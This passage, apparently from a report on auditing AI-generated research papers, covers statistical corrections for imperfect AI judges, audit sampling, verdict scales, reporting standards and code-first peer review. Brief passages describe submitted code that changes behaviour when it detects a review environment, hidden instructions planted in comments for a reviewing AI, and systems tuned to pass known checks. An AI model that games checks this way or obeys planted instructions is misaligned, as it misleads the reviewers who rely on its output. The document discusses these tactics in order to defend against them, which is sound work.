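If the checks flag 30% of papers, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the estimated fault rate p is (0.3 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. This is close to the raw 30% because the false alarms and the missed papers almost cancel out. They don't at lower fault rates, so if the checks had flagged 12% of papers, the same formula would give about 3%.

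The formula can't give a usable estimate when a detector flags almost nothing. With a specificity of 0.9, it gives a negative number whenever the checks flag fewer than 10% of papers. Kim and colleagues, who used this correction to estimate how often reviewers repeated one another, set negative results to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of automated customer transactions in which the AI judge flagged nothing, and concludes that no reweighting of its verdicts could recover the true error rate. Estimating the error rate in such a case requires sampling the items that passed.

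The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes their uncertainty. If experts had measured the two rates on 50 faulty and 50 sound papers, the interval for the batch would run from about 14% to 42%. That is wider than the interval from the 30 direct audits, even though it took 100 labeled papers.

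The correction is therefore most useful when those labels already exist. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on comparisons of chatbot answers and found that none was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. Direct audits would also be slightly better than the correction with the detector in the example.

### Error rates measured on other systems' papers

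The formula assumes that the checks have the same error rates on this batch as on the papers used to measure those rates. The table shows how much the estimate for the same 60 flags depends on that assumption.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated share of faulty papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 17% |

Sensitivity can easily change by this much. The detector of invented tables described earlier missed far more of GPT-5.2's papers than of GPT-4o's. If an organizer measured sensitivity on an older system's papers, where faults were easier to see, the formula would make a newer system look better than it is.

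The problem is worse when comparing two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

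The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The formula divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends reporting the value separately for each system, with a confidence interval, and weakening the conclusion when the value is low or differs between systems.

### Prediction-powered inference

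*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining many automatic labels with a few accurate ones. To estimate an average, the method first averages the automatic labels over the whole batch, then subtracts their average error, measured on the items that also have accurate labels.

Suppose the organizer had instead picked all 30 papers for audit at random from the whole batch. The checks flagged 10 of them (33.3%), and the experts found 9 faulty (30%). The checks therefore overstated the rate by 3.3 points in the sample. Subtracting this from the 30% flagged in the whole batch gives an estimated fault rate of 26.7%. Using the flags this way would reduce the margin of error from about 15 points to about 12.

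The method also works for scores. If an AI reviewer gives the 200 papers an average of 5.2, but rates the audited papers 1.5 points higher on average than experts do, the corrected average is 3.7. Even a far too lenient AI reviewer doesn't bias this result, as long as the audited papers are a random sample.

Poor automatic labels can still make an estimate less precise. PPI++, a later version, chooses how much weight to give them, but it has to estimate that weight from the same small audit sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the audit labels alone only if the two kinds of label are correlated strongly enough. For normally distributed data and 30 audit labels, the correlation has to be at least 0.19. The correlation in the example is about 0.69, but the threshold is only a guide because yes-or-no verdicts are not normally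 distributed.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of expert labels. In the example, a margin of 5 points would require about 100 audits, or half the batch.

The method requires new audits for each batch because it assumes that the labeled papers resemble the rest. The correction formula can reuse old labels even if the share of faulty papers has changed, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. The organizer has little reason to assume they have, since 30 new audits are available.

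### Gates and averages

The organizer may also want to decide which individual papers to accept. One option is to average each paper's scores on several properties.

| Property, scored from 0 to 100 | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 100 | 75 |
| Citations | 95 | 75 |
| Numbers traceable to a run | 0 | 80 |
| Method matches the code | 90 | 75 |
| Novelty | 90 | 65 |
| Average | 75 | 74 |

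Paper A's code never ran, and the system invented every result. Paper A still has the higher average because its high scores for form and citations offset the missing experiment. A gate avoids this by rejecting any paper that fails an essential check, whatever its other scores.

Averages and gates can give very different impressions of a system. In ResearchGym, which Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent completed an average of 26.5% of its subtasks but beat the strongest supplied method in only one of 15 runs. Gate results are also easy to misread. In a test of machine-written related-work sections, one model had a faithfulness pass rate of 20%, meaning that every citation passed in 20% of the sections. The share of individual citations that passed could have been much higher.

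A gate with many conditions will reject many sound papers. If a paper has to pass 20 independent checks, and each wrongly fails 2% of sound papers, about a third of sound papers will fail. A better gate tests only for a few faults that would invalidate the paper, such as invented results or training on test data, and an expert confirms each failure. The other scores, preferably reported separately, can then help compare the papers that pass.

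### Verified, contradicted or not checkable

An auditor may be unable to decide whether a claim is true, so the audit needs three possible verdicts for each claim. A claim is verified if the evidence supports it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and not checkable if the evidence is missing or insufficient.

Suppose five of the 14 papers in the passed group that seemed sound had no logs, so the experts could not check their main results. Weighted to the whole batch, 48% of papers are then verified, 29% contradicted and 23% not checkable. The fault rate is 29% if the uncheckable papers are counted as sound and 52% if they are counted as faulty. Leaving those five papers out gives 31%, which assumes that papers without logs are as reliable as papers with them.

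The organizer should report the shares of papers that were sound, faulty and uncheckable. If uncheckable papers counted as sound, a developer could improve a system's results by deleting its logs. Counting them as faulty would mean reporting errors in some honest work where nobody had found any.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a similar scale for checking a paper against its logs, with four outcomes: consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent and unavailable. Separating inconclusive from unavailable is useful because more expert time may settle an inconclusive case, while only the developer can supply an unavailable log.

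### What a fair comparison has to report

The 29% estimate describes the 200 papers the organizer received. If the developer made 600 attempts and submitted the best 200, the estimate does not describe the system's normal output. In that case, if all attempts cost about the same, the cost per sound paper is also three times the figure calculated from the 200 submitted papers alone.

| What to report | Why it matters |
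|---|---|
| Attempts made, and how many were discarded and why | Discarded failures make a system look more reliable and cheaper |
| Who selected the papers, and by what rule | A person who picks the best drafts contributes to the result |
| Time, computing and model budgets, including for baselines | A system may win only because it spent more |
| Where people intervened | Hidden human work can look like the system's ability |
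| Which files the auditors received | Missing files change both the faults found and the share not checkable |
| Judge model, version, prompt and measured error rates | Sensitivity measured for one version may not hold for the next |
| How the audit sample was drawn, with verdicts for each group | Readers need these to recalculate the weighted estimate |

Extra attempts can substantially raise the success rate. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that Zhang and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o1-preview reached the medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it reached that standard at least once in 34.1% of the competitions.

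Ding and colleagues found that 67% of 24 research systems disclosed their attempts and selection policy, and 88% stated where people intervened. The first figure is rough, because a second coder who read only abstracts agreed with the original coding of selection policy on just six of ten sampled systems. They also cite an audit of well-known agent benchmarks whose papers disclosed almost nothing about the cost of running the models.

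When a judge model changes, the organizer can measure the new version's error rates by running it on papers that experts have already labeled. This requires no further expert work, but the labeled papers still need to resemble the ones the model will judge.

### Code-first peer review

Many of these reporting problems would be smaller if conferences collected the evidence themselves. In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes that authors submit code, data, settings and a short list of claims, each linked to the script that tests it. An AI system run by the conference rebuilds the software environment, runs the experiments and writes a report for human reviewers. Authors can't edit the report directly, but they can correct their files or claims, and the system then runs the work again.

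Chen's invented example is a scheduling method for network traffic. The claim that it reduces delays is supported, but only on synthetic data. The claim that it maintains data flow when packets are lost is partly supported, because one baseline crashed in the hardest test. The claim that it works on real 5G networks has no evidence, so the report marks it unsupported instead of repeating it in weaker words.

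This proposal would suit machine-written papers well, since a research system can produce the list of claims and the logs as it works. Reviewers would also see missing evidence before they read any persuasive prose. But Chen has not built or tested the system, and running everyone's code would be expensive, so for large experiments the proposal uses smaller test runs and a sample of full runs. Theoretical work and experiments on private data or special hardware also fit the proposal poorly.

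False accusations would be another drawback. In a trial of PaperDoctor, graduate students judged 1,299 problems that it reported in 30 of their own unfinished papers. They accepted 70.6% as real and rejected or were unsure about the rest, about 13 per paper. At that rate, the 200 papers would produce about 2,500 doubtful reports. Many would concern minor points, and authors may be reluctant to accept criticism, but a conference would still need people to hear appeals. For a wholly machine-written paper, it would also have to decide who may appeal.

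Submitted files can also compromise the reviewing system. Chen warns that code may behave differently when it detects a review environment, and that comments or documentation may contain hidden instructions to the AI. The conference would have to isolate the code and treat all submitted text as untrusted. As a less demanding first step, it could require the list of claims and the result files, then run the code for only a random sample of papers.

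### Keeping some checks from developers

A developer who knows how a check works can revise papers until they pass, just as a system can optimize its papers for an AI reviewer's score. Suppose the developer tunes its system to pass the organizer's checks, and the share of flagged papers falls from 30% to 12%.

With the old error rates, the correction formula now gives a fault rate of 3%. But the true rate could be 29% if the checks' sensitivity has fallen to 17%. The flags alone can't distinguish these two cases, but new audits of papers that passed could.

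The organizer should therefore publish the standards but withhold some details of the checks, such as test data, the exact prompts for some judges, and the choice of papers to audit. Several benchmarks already withhold test data. In MLRC-Bench, for example, agents choose their best version on development data, and the evaluators then score it on a hidden test. Drawing the audit sample after submission is especially useful because it works even if everything else about the audit is public.

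Keeping a check secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The error in İlter's 17% rate of phantom citations was discovered because a reader questioned the published breakdown. The organizer can give a withheld check to an independent reviewer before using it, publish it after the results are final, and replace it for the next batch. Comparing a system's results on public and withheld checks of similar difficulty would also show whether its developer had tuned it to the public ones.
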